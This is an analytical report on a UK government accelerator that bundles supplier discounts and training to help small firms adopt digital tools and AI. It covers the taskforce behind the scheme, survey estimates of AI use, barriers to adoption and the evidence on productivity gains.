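Six months is also a more useful trial period than the usual 30 days. A VAT-registered shop normally files a return every three months, so it could complete at least one before deciding, and would probably see both a busy and a quiet period. BT's AI Receptionist takes less time to judge. A restaurant could listen to how it handles bookings for a few weeks and, with a monthly contract, cancel if customers hate it.

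But the subscription is only part of the cost of trying accounting software. If setting up Xero takes 10 hours of the owner's time, valued at £20 an hour, a six-month trial costs £434 at list price and £211.70 through the accelerator, so the 95% discount cuts the total by only about half. With Xero's ordinary 90% offer, the trial would cost £223.40. Free training that saved one hour of setup would be worth more than the accelerator's extra £11.70 discount.

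## How did the partnership come about?

The accelerator began as a recommendation from the SME Digital Adoption Taskforce, whose 13 members included people from four of the companies that now make offers through the accelerator. It launched two years and eight months after the taskforce was created, and the UK had three prime ministers in that time.

### The taskforce

Jeremy Hunt, then chancellor, announced the taskforce in the Spring Budget of 2024, and the Department for Business and Trade set it up that April. Labour kept it after winning the general election in July. In the autumn Budget, the new chancellor, Rachel Reeves, extended its remit and asked for an interim report in early 2025. In Xero's *The UK’s digital roadmap for SMEs*, the company's representative on the taskforce attributed the group's survival to widespread agreement on the benefits of digital technology. The low cost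 of an advisory group probably also helped.

According to its official description, the SME Digital Adoption Taskforce focused on "mass-market, basic digital technology", such as software for managing customers or selling online. AI became a subject later, and five of the ten recommendations in the final report had AI in their titles. This history may explain why the accelerator mixes bookkeeping and broadband with AI training.

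Phil Smith chaired the group. Four members came from the software companies Xero, Intuit, Sage and Kyriba, which makes software for managing company cash. Others came from Lloyds Banking Group and techUK, the technology industry's trade body. The Federation of Small Businesses (FSB) and the British Chambers of Commerce represented the customers. The remaining members came from Enterprise Nation, the consultancy Public First, and two charities, Be the Business and Pro Bono Economics.

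The SME Digital Adoption Taskforce's *Interim report* (2025) did not include a partnership with suppliers among its five recommendations. It did argue, in a chapter on working with industry, that relying too much on government would weaken any programme. Trade bodies, accountants and technology companies already had small firms' attention, so they could spread the word at less cost to the taxpayer.

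The taskforce wanted to start with firms of 10 to 49 employees that had already shown an interest in business support. These firms were the most likely to take up an offer, and their experience could be used to improve the offer for others. The accelerator is for a much broader group, from sole traders upwards, with an emphasis on the high street.

### The ten recommendations

The SME Digital Adoption Taskforce submitted its final report in June 2025, and the government published it on 31 July with its Small Business Plan. The taskforce's main aim was that by 2035 the UK's SMEs would be "the most digitally capable" and AI confident in the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies. It supported this aim with an estimate that a 1% rise in SMEs' productivity would add £94 billion a year to the economy.

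Enterprise Nation reported that the government had backed all ten recommendations, but the government's detailed responses were more cautious in places. Most of those responses appear in techUK's *Industry-led SME Digital Adoption Taskforce release final report with UK Government response* (2025).

| Recommendation | Taskforce's deadline | Known progress by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A public-private initiative led from 10 Downing Street | July 2026 | Accelerator launched in December |
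| 2. A minister accountable for SMEs' digital and AI adoption | January 2026 | Minister named in July 2025, but others have since led the work |
| 3. An online AI adviser for SMEs | July 2026 | Government promised to study feasibility; no known launch |
| 4. A review of financial support | July 2026 | Government agreed to build on existing evidence; no known review |
| 5. Technology advice in the Business Growth Service | January 2026 | Website and webinars |
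| 6. An awareness campaign | January 2026 | Digital Skills Roadshows from August 2026 |
| 7. Research on behaviour and internationally comparable data | January 2026 | Government promised an update for spring 2026 |
| 8. Wider reforms, such as electronic invoicing | Ongoing | Electronic VAT invoices due from April 2029 |
| 9. Delivery through trusted local and industry partners | July 2026 | Accelerator, with 17 technology and finance firms |
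| 10. Testing support and adjusting it | Ongoing | Local pilots |

### Sixteen months to the launch

In November 2025, Blair McDougall, then the minister for small business, met technology companies, banks and business groups at Sage's London office to discuss how to carry out the report. According to Enterprise Nation's *What it'll take to get more SMEs adopting technology in 2026* (2025), McDougall said government should not try to deliver everything itself, and its strengths were bringing people together and removing obstacles. The group agreed to design one overarching campaign for the many existing schemes, with local networks doing most of the delivery. It expected to have evidence by spring that more small firms were using the tools.

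Sage also hosted a public event for the report. According to Enterprise Nation's *Inside the launch of the SME Digital Adoption Taskforce report* (2025), Smith complained there that government schemes, bank initiatives and local projects rarely added up to a clear offer. Smith also thought owners trusted other owners more than they trusted technologists or officials.

The industry meeting at 10 Downing Street followed in early 2026. Google presented its AI skills training, Xero its "Unlock your Numbers" programme, and Enterprise Nation its Tech Hub. The presenters broadly agreed that training should be personalised, focused on particular tasks and available when it suits the business.

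One attendee said that their company's AI work was saving small firms 2 to 10 hours a week and increasing revenues by 40%. The Small Business Commissioner, whose office published an account of the meeting, welcomed this as "the evidence for action". The evidence is weak, because the account omits the company's name and how it measured the results. Firms that volunteer for an AI programme may also have already been growing faster than others.

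The companies wanted the government to link to their training from its websites and to appear at events "with speakers and endorsement". The accelerator gave them a campaign page and a festival. A web page does little for businesses that are not yet online, and the attendees also discussed using physical spaces to help them.

In the March parliamentary answer *Digital Technology*, McDougall (2026) confirmed that more than one such roundtable was taking place and promised a progress update on the taskforce's recommendations in the spring. The department published a progress report in July, but it covered the whole Small Business Plan. Digital adoption was one item alongside late payments, business rates and energy costs, judging by the summary from ICAEW, the chartered accountants' professional body, in *Government sets out next steps for Small Business Plan* (2026).

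By then the roundtables had a more definite goal, which Enterprise Nation's *One year of the Small Business Plan* (2026) describes as a "curated set of support" by the end of the summer. McDougall compared it to the way businesses already use accountants and lawyers, in that an owner should be able to find the right help without becoming an expert in AI.

The launch came roughly three months after the end of August. A change of government leadership may have caused some of the delay. Andy Burnham became prime minister in July and reshuffled the cabinet on the 20th, according to a photo caption in *Government launches AI competition to help UK firms improve public services* (Woollacott, 2026). By December the department had a new name, and Lord Leong was the minister for small business.

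### The proposal and the result

The taskforce modelled its first recommendation on Tech City, a 2010 government initiative that promoted the cluster of technology companies in east London. It wanted the prime minister to invite small firms, their representatives and leaders of major companies to a series of meetings at Downing Street, where they would design a "public-private vehicle" to provide resources and expertise. The taskforce chose Downing Street because it thought no department had as much power to bring people together.

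The government's response differed slightly, agreeing to convene industry partners "with No10" but not promising that Downing Street would lead. The Department for Business and Trade called and organised the meeting in early 2026. Its successor launched the accelerator, and the press release does not name the prime minister.

The accelerator is also looser than a "vehicle", which suggests an organisation with its own staff, budget or at least a shared plan. The 17 firms kept their own programmes and rules, which made the accelerator easier to agree on because no company had to pay into a common fund or give up control of its training. But nobody outside the department seems to be responsible for whether the whole package works.

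Small firms may have had less influence than the taskforce intended. The Small Business Commissioner's account describes the Downing Street meeting as one of industry leaders. In *Taking small businesses to the heart of Government to talk digital*, Gibbs describes leading a delegation of small firms to a separate meeting with Downing Street's business engagement team. They discussed what stops firms going digital and how well the available support works, but it isn't clear whether their answers affected the choice of offers.

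The partners are a narrower group than the taskforce suggested. Its ninth recommendation named accountants, bookkeepers and trade bodies as well as technology firms. The taskforce considered their absence one of the major failings of Help to Grow: Digital, the government's earlier software discount scheme. None of the accelerator's 17 firms is an accountancy practice or a trade body, although the British Chambers of Commerce is helping with Google's events. Many owners would probably give more weight to an accountant's advice than to a government web page.

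### A minister, an adviser, money and data

Four of the other recommendations affect how useful the accelerator can be. The taskforce wanted one named minister to answer for progress until 2035, and the government immediately gave the job to Baroness Jones, who worked in both the business and technology departments. But less than four months later McDougall was leading the discussions with industry, and Lord Leong fronted the launch. It is unclear whether either formally took over the responsibility. Keeping one person accountable for that long is difficult when ministers change this often.

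The online adviser was the most ambitious of the four. The taskforce called it a "CTO as a service", after the chief technology officer who chooses and manages technology in a large company. A small firm would answer questions about its business, and an AI tool would suggest products and point the owner to more specialised help.

In its interim report, the taskforce estimated that a service of this kind would cost about £50 million over ten years, including promotion. It hoped to reach 300,000 to 450,000 businesses, at roughly £110 to £170 each. The taskforce made this rough estimate of reach by scaling up the numbers from similar programmes in Singapore and New Zealand to the UK's business population. New Zealand's figure counted registrations, so many of those firms may have done little after signing up.

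Even so, the adviser would fill an obvious gap. The café owner from earlier has to work through 17 companies' offers to find the four or five worth having, and current AI models could easily do that in a few minutes. The government promised only to define what the adviser should do and explore whether it was feasible. The nearest thing in the accelerator is Microsoft's personalised plan, but Microsoft has its own software to sell.

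The taskforce also asked for a review of financial support because the evidence on grants and tax relief was mixed. It wanted to know which past incentives had changed firms' behaviour, whether accountants or other advisers could deliver them, and how the public and private sectors might share the cost. The accelerator went ahead with discounts before anyone had published answers. That matters less than it would if public money funded the discounts, but the department could have used them to answer some of these questions at little cost. It could have asked Xero, for example, to offer some new customers three months at 95% off and others six, and then compared how many were still using the software a year later.

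Without better data, nobody will be able to tell whether the UK has met the 2035 ambition. The taskforce wanted the UK to rejoin the European Union's Digital Economy and Society Index, which compares countries' use of technology, or to publish equivalent figures. That would be a useful start, but of the UK's six G7 rivals, only France, Germany and Italy are EU members, so comparisons with the United States, Canada and Japan would need other sources.

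### The government's other AI measures

The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade presents the accelerator as part of a wider effort that includes AI Skills Boost, a joint initiative with industry to give the workforce the skills to use AI confidently. AI Skills Boost focuses on individual workers rather than businesses, though this distinction may make little practical difference to a shop with two employees.

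The government also has a £200 million fund to train businesses in AI and help them adopt it and use it more widely, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government pumps £200m into AI skills and adoption* (2026). The fund dates from June, and there is no sign that any of it pays for the accelerator. It is four times the taskforce's estimate of its online adviser's cost over a decade, so a shortage of money for AI adoption can't alone explain why there is no adviser.

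The government will test a more concentrated approach in Barnsley, South Yorkshire, which it announced as the UK's first "Tech Town" at the Downing Street meeting. It will try out AI across the whole community, including in healthcare and education, and local SMEs will get more support through an expansion of the town's Seam Digital Campus. A bakery in Barnsley could get in-person help from people who know the area, whereas one in Cornwall would have to rely on a web page. The organisers recognised this problem, and the Small Business Commissioner's account includes the question of how a model that works in Barnsley could reach every part of the country.

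In October, the chancellor, John Healey, announced a larger package to spread the benefits of AI to "every postcode", help British AI companies grow and protect the country from threats (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). A small firm looking for help could now come across AI Skills Boost, the roadshows, the Business Growth Service and the accelerator, all within a few months. Participants at the meeting in Sage's office had wanted a single campaign because owners already faced too many logos and websites.

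### Was the advice impartial?

Xero, Intuit, Sage and Lloyds helped write the advice that led to a government page promoting their products. Smith, the chair, previously spent a decade running Cisco, another of the 17 firms, in the UK and Ireland. Emma Jones, the founder of Enterprise Nation, was a member. Enterprise Nation now delivers Visa's programme, helps with Google's events and works with the department on the Backing Your Business campaign.

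By November 2025, Jones had become the Small Business Commissioner, a public official who handles small firms' complaints about late payment. Jones's office published the favourable account of the Downing Street meeting, where Enterprise Nation was one of the three presenters.

The industry's influence began before the taskforce existed. In September 2023, techUK called for an industry-led forum on digital adoption and a minister responsible for it, in a report developed with Intuit, Xero and Sage. The government later provided both. In the foreword to the taskforce's final report, Smith thanks two people for drafting the report, one from techUK and the other a former techUK employee at Public First.

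There is no evidence that any member acted improperly, and all these connections are public. The more realistic worry is that a group with so many suppliers will tend to see the problem as firms buying too little software. The interim report has some signs of this, including two case studies that could have come from advertisements. One is about a tree surgeon whose business grew after switching from handwritten invoices to Xero. The other features a jewellery maker who uses QuickBooks and the email marketing service Mailchimp, both owned by Intuit, and credits Mailchimp with a return of 1,006% in three months.

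The suppliers did not get everything they wanted, however. The interim report suggested acting against poor market practices and making it easier to switch products, and Xero, Intuit and Sage could lose customers from either change. But the final list left out data portability, while the accelerator did include the suppliers' discounts.

The FSB and the British Chambers of Commerce could have objected if the advice had served only the sellers. The FSB raised lock-in as a reason firms avoid new software. Three of the suppliers compete directly with each other, which makes it harder for any one of them to use the scheme to its own advantage, though all three want to sell more accounting software.

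The taskforce's main argument for involving suppliers was that they can reach firms that government can't. This is plausible, since a company like Xero or Lloyds can contact its small business customers at any time. The taskforce's evidence was Enterprise Nation's Tech Hub, which had helped almost 40,000 businesses by early 2025, according to Enterprise Nation. That figure measures reach and doesn't show how good the advice was.

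Singapore made a similar choice when it put large technology suppliers at the centre of its policy for small firms, according to *Main findings from the consultation process* by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The OECD thinks involving suppliers may help, even though people it consulted complained of aggressive sales practices, unsuitable products and poor support after the sale.

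Suppliers are well placed to teach people how to use their products, but they are a poor source of advice on which to buy. The taskforce's research found that SMEs wanted "impartial advice" on AI, and its online adviser could have provided some if the government had kept it independent of the suppliers. For now, an owner choosing between Xero, QuickBooks and Sage will probably ask an accountant, who may prefer the one their practice already uses.

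## How many small firms use AI, and what holds others back?

About a third of UK businesses use AI, according to the best official surveys, and the share has been rising quickly. More than half of the firms that don't use it consider it irrelevant to them, and a discount does little to change that view.

### The department's survey

The most detailed official evidence is the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), which came out a month before the accelerator. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned it. Interviewers telephoned a representative sample of 3,503 businesses between 7 January and 21 April 2026, then held longer interviews with 50 of them. The report also has case studies of seven organisations that use AI, including a hotel, a fashion retailer and an event venue.

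*Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026) reports that 32% of businesses used at least one AI technology, twice the share in the first survey a year earlier. The first survey ran from February to May 2025, according to Technopolis, one of the two companies that carried it out.

| Position on AI | 2025 survey | 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Uses at least one AI technology | 16% | 32% |
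| Plans to use it | 5% | 6% |
| Has no current plans | 29% | 24% |
| Considers it not relevant | 51% | 38% |

The 2025 figures add up to 101% because of rounding. Sampling error can't explain the rise in use, since the margin of error on a simple random sample of this size is less than two percentage points. If use kept growing at the same rate after the interviews, it would have passed 40% by the time the accelerator launched.

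Larger firms were ahead, at 52%. Dwelly, a lettings company developing AI for property management, compared the industries and found the highest use in information and communication (61%), followed by real estate (45%). Finance and business services were both at 39%. In a separate survey in June 2026, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that only 13% of construction firms used AI.

### Wide use, little depth

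Firms use AI mainly for office work. In the department's survey, 81% of firms that used AI or planned to named administration as a use, 71% marketing and 66% IT. Tools that generate text are the most common, as they were in 2025, when 85% of AI users had them, according to DSIT's *AI Adoption Research*.

The *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026), also commissioned by DSIT, gives more detail on the smallest firms. The research company Ipsos interviewed 4,450 businesses for it between October 2025 and January 2026. Among sole traders that handle digital data, 28% used AI to research information, for example in place of a search engine, but only 4% used a customer service chatbot. Only 18% of the sole traders that used AI had connected it to their other software, compared with 57% of large businesses.

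In June, the ONS asked firms for the first time how extensively they used AI. Of the firms with 10 or more employees that used AI, only 10% said "extensively". The average number of AI technologies per firm using AI had risen only slightly since September 2023, from about 1.4 to 1.6.

Among firms that use AI, the smallest may use it more intensively than the largest. In the ONS survey, 17% of AI users with fewer than 10 employees said they used it extensively, against 9% of those with 250 or more. The European Central Bank found a similar pattern in the EU, according to PYMNTS's *Only 7% of EU Companies Considered ‘Intensive’ AI Users*. This makes sense, because a single keen user makes up half the staff of a two-person firm. But large firms were much more likely to tell the ONS that they weren't sure how extensively they used AI.

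Survey answers about how often firms use AI are hard to interpret. In the 2025 government survey, 53% of AI users said they used it constantly. Yet *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia and found that they used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. A firm could fairly describe its use as constant if someone there always has a chatbot open, even if the boss rarely uses it.

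Young reports that the bank NatWest found AI was transforming the organisation at only 6% of the businesses that used it. If about a third of firms use AI, that is roughly 2% of all firms.

Many businesses spend little or nothing on AI. The ONS found that free software was the most common way to adopt it in retail, hospitality and manufacturing, while construction and professional firms were more likely to buy it. In the department's survey, 65% of businesses using AI or planning to use it expected their AI budgets to grow, but for a café that uses a free chatbot, this might mean going from spending nothing to spending £20 a month.

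### Why estimates run from 21% to 88%

Enterprise Nation published one of the lowest recent estimates of AI use in its *Digital and AI adoption among UK SMEs*, for which the polling company Strand Partners surveyed 1,320 owners and managers online in May 2026. SMEWeb's *Only a fifth of small businesses regularly use AI* reports that 21% regularly use AI and only 6% have embedded it in their business.

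Intuit, which surveys small businesses for its QuickBooks brand, published the highest figure for AI use. Business Quarter's *British SMEs overtake US AI adoption* (2026) reports that 88% of the British firms Intuit surveyed used AI regularly, up from 68% in October 2025.

Several other estimates fall near the middle. The FSB put use at 55%, according to *FSB Calls For AI “Model Cards” For Small Firms* (Clark, 2026). A survey by the British Chambers of Commerce and the IT company Atos, in which 94% of respondents were SMEs, found that 54% of firms used AI, according to *Most UK firms now use AI as SMEs see roles unchanged* (IT Brief UK, 2026). Ingham also cites 47% from Simply Business, which sells insurance to small firms.

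| Who commissioned or ran the survey | Businesses counted | Share using AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise Nation | SMEs | 21%, regularly | SMEWeb |
| ONS | 0 to 9 employees | 28% | ONS |
| DSIT, AI adoption survey | UK businesses | 32% | Ingham |
| ONS | 10 or more employees | 35% | ONS |
| DSIT, data survey | Businesses that handle digital data | 41% | UK government |
| Simply Business | Small businesses | 47% | Ingham |
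| British Chambers of Commerce and Atos | Mostly SMEs | 54% | IT Brief UK |
| FSB | Small businesses | 55% | Clark |
| Academics and central banks | Firms with a senior executive who answered | 71% | ONS |
| Intuit | Small businesses | 88%, regularly | Business Quarter |

Estimates vary partly because surveys define AI differently. The ONS gives businesses a list of specific technologies and counts any firm that uses at least one. The government's data survey gave ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini as examples and included free tools, so an owner who sometimes asks a chatbot about VAT would probably say they use AI.

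The figures also cover different businesses, because the data survey's 41% leaves out firms that don't handle digital data. If none of those firms use AI, the share of all businesses using it is about 35%, very close to the department's figure.

Three quarters of UK businesses have no employees, so sole traders could have a large effect on any average. In the data survey, however, 40% of sole traders used AI, almost the same as the 41% of other firms with fewer than 10 people. The share was 51% among firms with 10 to 49 employees and highest among those with 250 or more, at 82%. The ONS leaves firms with fewer than 10 employees out of its main figure because a few of their answers can disproportionately affect the total.

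Survey results also depend on who answers. An executive may say the firm uses AI because one team does, while someone in another department may know nothing about it. Staff can also use AI without telling their employer. The ONS found that 55% of employees used AI for work or education, well above the share of businesses using it. The choice of respondent probably matters less in a three-person shop, where the owner can see what everyone is doing.

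None of this easily explains the gap between Enterprise Nation and Intuit, since both reported regular use by small firms. Strand Partners matched its sample to the country's SMEs by region, size and sector. If Intuit's respondents were more used to business software than the average owner, its figure would be too high for small firms as a whole. Each result also suits its publisher, since Enterprise Nation supports firms that haven't adopted AI and Intuit sells software with AI in it.

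The official surveys deserve more weight because they use large samples and publish their methods, although only 27% of the businesses the ONS approached replied. They put AI use among firms with fewer than 10 people between 28% and 38%, once the data survey's figures include firms without digital data. Every survey that gives an earlier figure shows use growing. The British Chambers of Commerce's earlier figure was 35%, in 2025, and the FSB's was 20%, in 2023.

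### Does the UK lag behind its competitors?

The department justified the accelerator partly by saying that the UK trails its international competitors in adopting technology. The UK does trail the United States in adopting AI, but apparently not Europe.

The ONS cites research by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis which found that 43% of American workers used generative AI in their jobs in early 2026, compared with around 36% of British workers. The shares in France, Germany and Italy were lower. The survey of executives found a similar gap, with 78% of US firms and 71% of UK firms using AI.

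The UK looks well ahead of the EU in AI use. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that about 20% of EU businesses with 10 or more employees used AI in 2025, according to Ipsos' *Making AI work for Europe* (2026). The ONS figure for UK firms of the same size is 35%, but it dates from June 2026, and use has been rising fast. If the UK share rose evenly from 12% in September 2023, it would have been about 27% in mid-2025, still higher than the EU's. But the UK doesn't lead in information and communication, where 62% of EU firms used AI in 2025 and 58% of UK firms did a year later.

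These comparisons are weak evidence about the accelerator's target group. Eurostat's figure leaves out firms with fewer than 10 staff, and the surveys of workers and executives cover businesses of all sizes. Intuit compared small firms directly and found British ones ahead of American ones for the first time. Its 88% figure is hard to believe, but the ranking could still be right if the survey overstates use equally in both countries. If the ranking is right, the government's claim would be wrong for the firms it wants to help.

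The comparisons also leave out Canada and Japan, so they can't show whether the UK is on course to lead the G7 by 2035. The department's claim was about technology in general, which includes much older products such as accounting software. In the government's 2025 research, *Understanding technology adoption among UK SMEs*, small firms reported high use of basic digital technology. That is encouraging, though firms in other countries might report higher use.

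### No need, or no skills

The most common barrier is that owners see no need for AI. In the department's 2026 survey, 38% of all businesses considered it irrelevant to them, and 65% of non-users cited the lack of a clear business case or proven return. A perceived lack of need was also the most common barrier in 2025, according to *The AI skills gap uncovered*, a summary of the government's figures by the IT services company Nasstar.

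Some of these owners are probably right. A window cleaner with a full round and a waiting list may have little use for a chatbot. Others may not know what the tools can do, and it's hard to tell the two groups apart in a survey. The fall from 51% to 38% in a year suggests many owners are open to changing their minds.

A lack of skills comes second among the barriers, and it matters most to firms that already use AI or plan to. In 2026, limited skills, expertise or understanding of how to use AI was a barrier for 67% of users and 78% of firms that planned to adopt it, up from 54% and 68% in 2025. The increase may be real, as firms move on to harder tasks, but the 2026 wording also seems a little broader.

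The ONS found much less evidence of barriers. In June, 41% of firms with 10 or more employees reported none. Lack of expertise was most evident among firms with 100 to 249 employees, where it had delayed adoption at about 18%. But the ONS asked only about the previous three months, so it would miss an owner who gave up on AI last year.

About 62% of firms that lacked expertise were training existing staff, compared with 26% of firms that reported no barriers. Free courses could be useful to the firms that lack expertise. The ONS has also found that better-managed firms are more likely to adopt AI, so some of what owners describe as skills problems may be management problems.

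### Trust and security

Concern about data is widespread, but there is less evidence that it stops firms from using AI. In the research that BT and Small Business Britain commissioned, 63% of small businesses named data privacy and security as their biggest concerns. In the government's data survey, 73% of firms that handle digital data said they would be uncomfortable with outside companies using it to train AI, and 48% said "very uncomfortable".

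Many of these firms use AI anyway. In the same group, 41% use it and 73% are uncomfortable, so at least 14% of the group, or about a third of the AI users, must be in both categories. The true overlap is probably larger. Only 17% of the AI users had any AI policy for staff to follow, and most of those policies were informal.

The FSB's June 2026 report was about trust. Clark reports that a large majority of businesses were concerned about data, copyright and liability, even as their use of AI grew. An owner might ask who is responsible if a chatbot gives a customer the wrong price, or whether an AI-written advert copies someone else's work.

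The FSB wants AI companies to publish "model cards", short documents that explain things like what a model is for, how its developer tested it and where it tends to fail. Few café owners would read them, but accountants and trade bodies could use them to tell their clients or members which tools to avoid. The FSB also wants stronger protection for firms' data and intellectual property.

The FSB warned that the lack of trust could make the economy lose out on £42 billion a year from wider AI adoption. That estimate depends on how much the tools raise output, which is far less certain than how many firms use them.

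### Cost and time

Cost was the fourth most common barrier to AI in the 2025 government survey, named by 23% of businesses, compared with 28% for unclear regulation and 60% for skills. The ONS found that cost had prevented or delayed adoption at 7% to 14% of firms, depending on their size.

Business groups give cost more weight. Enterprise Nation lists cost, skills and the need for proof as the main barriers for SMEs. Two days after the accelerator launched, the British Chambers of Commerce called for more government help with smaller firms' financial, technical and workforce barriers, according to Business Quarter's *British businesses report productivity gains from AI* (2026). These positions are easier to reconcile if "cost" covers more than a subscription. A firm can open a chatbot for free, but it may need new software and someone to set it up if it wants AI to handle its stock orders.

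Lack of time comes last here only because none of these surveys gives a comparable figure for it. It could easily matter more than cost for the smallest firms. The hours an owner spends setting up accounting software can be worth about as much as the discount saves. Some owners who tell an interviewer they lack skills may mean they have never had time to learn.

Small firms also have trouble finding help, according to the FSB's November complaint about confusing support, which Evans reported. In Enterprise Nation's survey, 64% of SMEs would ask their accountant for advice on technology and 56% would search online, while only 22% would turn to the government.

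### Which barriers does a price cut address?

| Barrier, by strength of evidence | Main offers that address it | Does a price cut help? |
|---|---|---|
| No perceived need | Microsoft's 30-day plan, Google's events, free trials | A little, by making it cheaper to find out |
| Skills | Courses and coaching from Google, Intuit, Lloyds, Visa and others | No |
| Trust and security | Mastercard's academy, BT's cyber-attack exercises, Microsoft's security checks | No |
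| Cost | Discounts from Xero, Intuit, Sage and BT | Yes, until the discount ends |
| Time | Onboarding from Xero and Intuit | No |

The discounts mainly address cost, the fourth barrier. They apply mostly to accounting software, while the AI tools that small firms use most are often already free. At most, about a quarter of businesses said in 2025 that cost was keeping them from AI, and some of those would also have named a lack of skills, which a cheaper subscription doesn't fix.

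The training better matches what firms say they need, especially for the 6% that plan to use AI but haven't started. Only a third of such firms felt ready in the 2025 survey. On trust, no published offer promises owners more control over what an AI supplier does with their data.

The 38% who consider AI irrelevant are the hardest to help, because they have little reason to open a page of AI offers. Accounting software might introduce some of them to AI. A plumber who buys QuickBooks or Sage to comply with Making Tax Digital gets AI features with it, and may start using one to chase a late payment without having decided to adopt AI.

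## How much time and output can the tools save?

Digital tools probably save many owners some time, but there is much less evidence that small firms sell or earn more as a result. Ministers and the taskforce have relied on three figures, all less well supported by research than they sound: three and a half weeks saved a year, a productivity gain of 7% to 18% from each technology, and £94 billion for the economy.

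### Three and a half weeks

The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade says small firms could save this much time by making full use of basic technology, "from AI to accounting software". It credits research announced three years earlier in Enterprise Nation's *Small businesses could get three and a half weeks back* (2023). The original claim was that business owners could save "as much as" three and a half weeks with basic tools. The announcement described advances in generative AI as still to come, so the department seems to have added AI to an estimate that didn't include it.

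At 37.5 hours a week, three and a half weeks is about 131 hours a year, or 2.5 hours a week. That would be a big help to one person, and a sole trader's hours are all the hours the firm has. But in a café where the owner and five staff all work full time for 46 weeks a year, the same saving is only about 1.3% of the total hours.

The figure is also a maximum, and firms that already use the tools have less to gain. In the same research, 77% of businesses used cloud storage and file sharing, while only 29% had a system for managing customer relationships.

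The announcement doesn't give the sample size or explain the calculation. An earlier survey shows how a figure like this can arise. Enterprise Nation and Dropbox's *Breaking the ‘Can’t Adopt, Won’t Adopt’ Cycle in UK Tech Use* (2021) used an online poll of 901 owners and senior managers. Respondents were asked how much extra time "you personally" would have to spend working without any of the listed tools. The average answer was 12.5 hours a month, or 150 hours (four working weeks) a year.

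The 2023 research may have used a different question, but its results are close enough to the earlier survey's that the survey's weaknesses are worth knowing. Someone who has shared files online for years can only guess how long the work would take without doing so. The answers also cover time that users were already saving, whereas the department is describing time that firms could still save. The seven tools included video calls and electronic signatures but not accounting software, which has the largest discounts in the accelerator.

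The sample didn't look much like the country's small firms either. About 8% of respondents had more than 250 employees, so they weren't SMEs. Only 27% had no employees, compared with about three quarters of UK businesses. A few extreme answers don't seem to explain the average, though, since the middle respondent reported saving two to three hours a week.

If the 131 hours were typical, small firms would have little need for a discount. At £20 an hour, the time is worth £2,625 a year. Xero's Grow plan costs £468 a year at full price, and 10 hours of setup would add £200, so the software would pay for itself in the first year if it delivered about a quarter of the promised saving. Some owners may hesitate because they don't know this, but others may have good reason to expect a much smaller benefit.

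### A gain from each technology

Gareth Thomas, then the minister for small business, used the 7% to 18% range in a foreword to the final report of the SME Digital Adoption Taskforce. The range comes from a study by the Enterprise Research Centre (2018), a group of university researchers who study small firms. Their telephone survey covered 6,254 UK micro-businesses (one to nine employees) that had traded for at least three years. About 9% of the firms they approached took part.

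For each of seven technologies, the researchers compared sales per employee in 2018 between firms that had adopted it before 2015 and firms that had not. They used data from 4,975 firms and adjusted for differences in sector, size, age, exporting and several other characteristics.

Five of the technologies were associated with higher sales per employee. The difference ranged from 7.1% for computer-aided design to 18.4% for customer relationship management (CRM) software, which tracks a firm's customers and its contact with them. For web-based accounting software, the closest match to the accelerator's main discounts, it was 11.8%. The figure for computer-aided design is uncertain enough that the true difference could be zero.

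The government's 7% to 18% range leaves out the other two technologies, AI and machine learning, so it is no evidence that AI helps small firms. Sales per employee were about 20% lower in firms that used AI and 7% lower in those that used machine learning. The researchers suggested that there were too few users, or that very early adopters had faced high costs. Only 2% of micro-businesses used AI in 2015, or about 100 firms in a sample of this size, so the results are poor evidence that AI harms small firms today.

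Sales per employee is also only a rough measure of productivity. If a kitchen fitter starts buying finished cabinets instead of building them, sales per employee may rise even though the fitter earns no more from each job. The government noted in a parliamentary answer, reproduced on the website Parallel Parliament, that the study focused on micro-businesses and used sales per employee, but Thomas's foreword mentions neither point.

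The range has changed further as others have repeated it. Business West's *Why aren't UK SMEs making the most of digital technologies?* attributes it to a 2024 evidence review for the Department for Business and Trade and applies it to enterprise resource planning software, which combines functions such as stock control and finance. The 2018 survey results don't include that software.

### Better-run firms

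The Enterprise Research Centre called its findings strong causal evidence because the firms had adopted the technology at least three years before the researchers measured sales. High sales in 2018 can't have caused a purchase in 2014, but a firm with high sales per employee in 2018 may well have had them in 2014 too, which could explain how it afforded the software. The published models do not adjust for sales before adoption.

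Suppose two bakeries have six employees each. One owner checks the cost of every product, trains the staff well and buys accounting software in 2014. The other keeps receipts in a drawer. By 2018, the first bakery sells 12% more per employee than the second. The software might explain all of the difference, or the first owner might have done just as well with a spreadsheet.

This is a realistic problem because the Office for National Statistics has found that better-managed firms are more likely to adopt AI. The 2018 study adjusted for the size of the leadership team but not for how well that team ran the business.

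The survey could also make technology look better than it was, because it left out firms that had closed. A firm that bought an expensive system in 2014, struggled with it and closed in 2016 could not have taken part in the 2018 phone survey.

A business also cannot add the five gains together and assume that buying five products would bring the 58% total. The researchers analysed each technology separately, but many firms use several, so the same well-run business could raise the results for cloud computing, CRM and accounting software.

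### What newer data show

Liñares-Zegarra and Wilson (2025), in *Technology Adoption and Productivity*, used a large government survey of SMEs to compare firms' use of technology in 2022 with their sales per worker in 2023. They counted owners who work in the business as workers, which matters a lot for the smallest firms. They also adjusted for earlier profitability, innovation and ambition to grow, which should remove some of the difference between well-run and badly run firms.

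| Technology | Micro-businesses, 2018 | SMEs, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing | 13.5% higher | About 16% higher |
| CRM software | 18.4% higher | Not tested |
| Web-based accounting | 11.8% higher | Not tested |
| E-commerce | 7.5% higher | Not tested |
| Computer-aided design | 7.1% higher | About 10% higher |
| Business analytics | Not tested | About 17% higher |
| AI | About 20% lower | About 8% higher, including robotics and automation |

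Cloud computing and business analytics (using a firm's past data to plan ahead) both had good results, but the result for AI was weaker. Firms that used AI, robotics or automation had about 8% higher sales per worker, but the difference was only marginally significant, so chance could plausibly explain it. The difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for the firms' other technologies.

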